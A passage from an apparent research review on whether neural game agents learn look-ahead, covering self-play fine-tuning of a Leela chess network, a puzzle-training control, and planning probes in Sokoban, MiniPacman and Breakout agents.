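It becomes very large if the new network assigns almost no probability to a move that the old one rated as likely. The main run lasted 2,000 training steps with 1,024 games in parallel, or about two million moves.

The share of puzzles solved rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and the share of mates in four solved rose from 77.2% to 81.4%. The network gained about 12 Elo points in games, with an error margin of about 8. These gains are small, but they came after very little training.

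The training corrected 1,595 of the original network's 6,840 mistakes on the puzzle positions, and it was more likely to correct a mistake when the original had given the right move a higher probability. The new network chose the right move in about 41% of the cases where the original had given it a probability above 30%, but in none of the 390 cases where the original had given it less than 5%. In 71% of the original's mistakes, the right move was its second choice.

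So training beyond imitation mostly reordered moves that the network already ranked highly. This fits the finding in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* that a smaller Leela network often ranks the right move first in a middle layer but then outputs a different one. Miłosz and colleagues conjecture that training on the results of games can restore such moves. Their experiments measured only the network's outputs, so they don't show whether its look-ahead became stronger or only gained more influence over the final choice.

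The absence of new discoveries is also weak evidence about what search-free training could achieve. Self-play can reward only moves that the network tries, and it rarely tries a move with a probability of 1%. Search also still influenced the new training, because it had shaped the starting weights, the old policy that the penalty protects, and the games from which the network learned to estimate its score. A much better test would start from random weights, use no search at any stage, and then repeat the patching and probing experiments. If look-ahead appeared in that network too, distillation could not explain it.

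The study also shows that changing the training signal can change the variety of training positions. This makes it hard to use chess to measure the effect of varied positions, because any effect on look-ahead could come from either change. Without any penalty, the network came to play one sequence of four opening moves, out of 197,281 legal sequences, with a probability of 99.9%. With the penalty, about 1,400 sequences covered 95% of its play, compared with 22,000 for the original network.

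A control experiment changed the training positions much more. Miłosz and colleagues trained the same starting network for 2,000 steps on puzzles and their solutions. It then solved 96.8% of unseen puzzles, a far larger gain than self-play produced, but won only 169 of 1,000 games against the original network and lost 730. The training apparently improved its play in sharp positions and worsened it in others. Because the network also learned from given solutions instead of game results, this experiment can't separate the effect of the positions from that of the training signal either. The original and retrained networks are still useful for testing whether better puzzle play comes with stronger look-ahead.

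### Games chosen because they need planning

Researchers chose these games deliberately. Guez and colleagues selected puzzle games that emphasise planning, and picked five Atari games for their "planning flavor". Bush and colleagues chose Sokoban because it is a common test of planning. The chess researchers were more selective, keeping only puzzles that a weak network fails and a strong one solves.

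This is a sensible way to find a first example, but it leaves two explanations open. Networks may learn plans only when a game requires them, or convolutional networks trained by reward may learn to represent routes in almost any grid game, whether or not they need them. Both explanations predict that networks will represent box routes in Sokoban. Only the second predicts route representations in games where simple rules are enough, and hardly anyone has looked for them there.

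Some suitable agents would be easy to study. Guez and colleagues trained DRC(3,3) to walk around obstacles on the 32 by 32 grid, where a map of distances would be enough, and measured only its success. They also trained it on Breakout, an Atari game in which the player removes bricks from a wall by bouncing a ball off them. Bush and colleagues suggest probing a Breakout agent for the bricks it intends to remove over the next ten hits.

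Breakout would be an especially useful test because its levels are not procedurally generated. Every game has the same wall, and the start varies only by a random wait of up to 30 steps. If researchers found a plan that steers the agent in Breakout, that would show that planning doesn't require generated levels. If they found none, the reason could be the fixed wall, the lower demand for planning or an unsuitable probe.

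### Which cases can tell us about the environment

A case can be evidence about the effect of the environment only if the training signal didn't already require planning and researchers have looked inside the network. The Sokoban agents meet both conditions. Leela and the maze networks that learned to draw the correct path don't meet the first. AdA meets neither, and the CoinRun and corner maze agents meet only the first.

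Even the Sokoban results show only that planning develops in this environment with several kinds of convolutional network. To measure the effect of the environment, researchers need to train the same network with the same method in at least two games. Only Bush and colleagues have done this and probed for future moves in both games, Sokoban and MiniPacman. The paths they could decode were shorter in MiniPacman than in Sokoban, and the MiniPacman agent revised its paths more heavily.

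This comparison suggests that the environment affects how far ahead a network plans and how often it revises the plan. It can't show which difference between the two games is responsible, and the MiniPacman results don't include a test of whether the paths affect the agent's actions. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.
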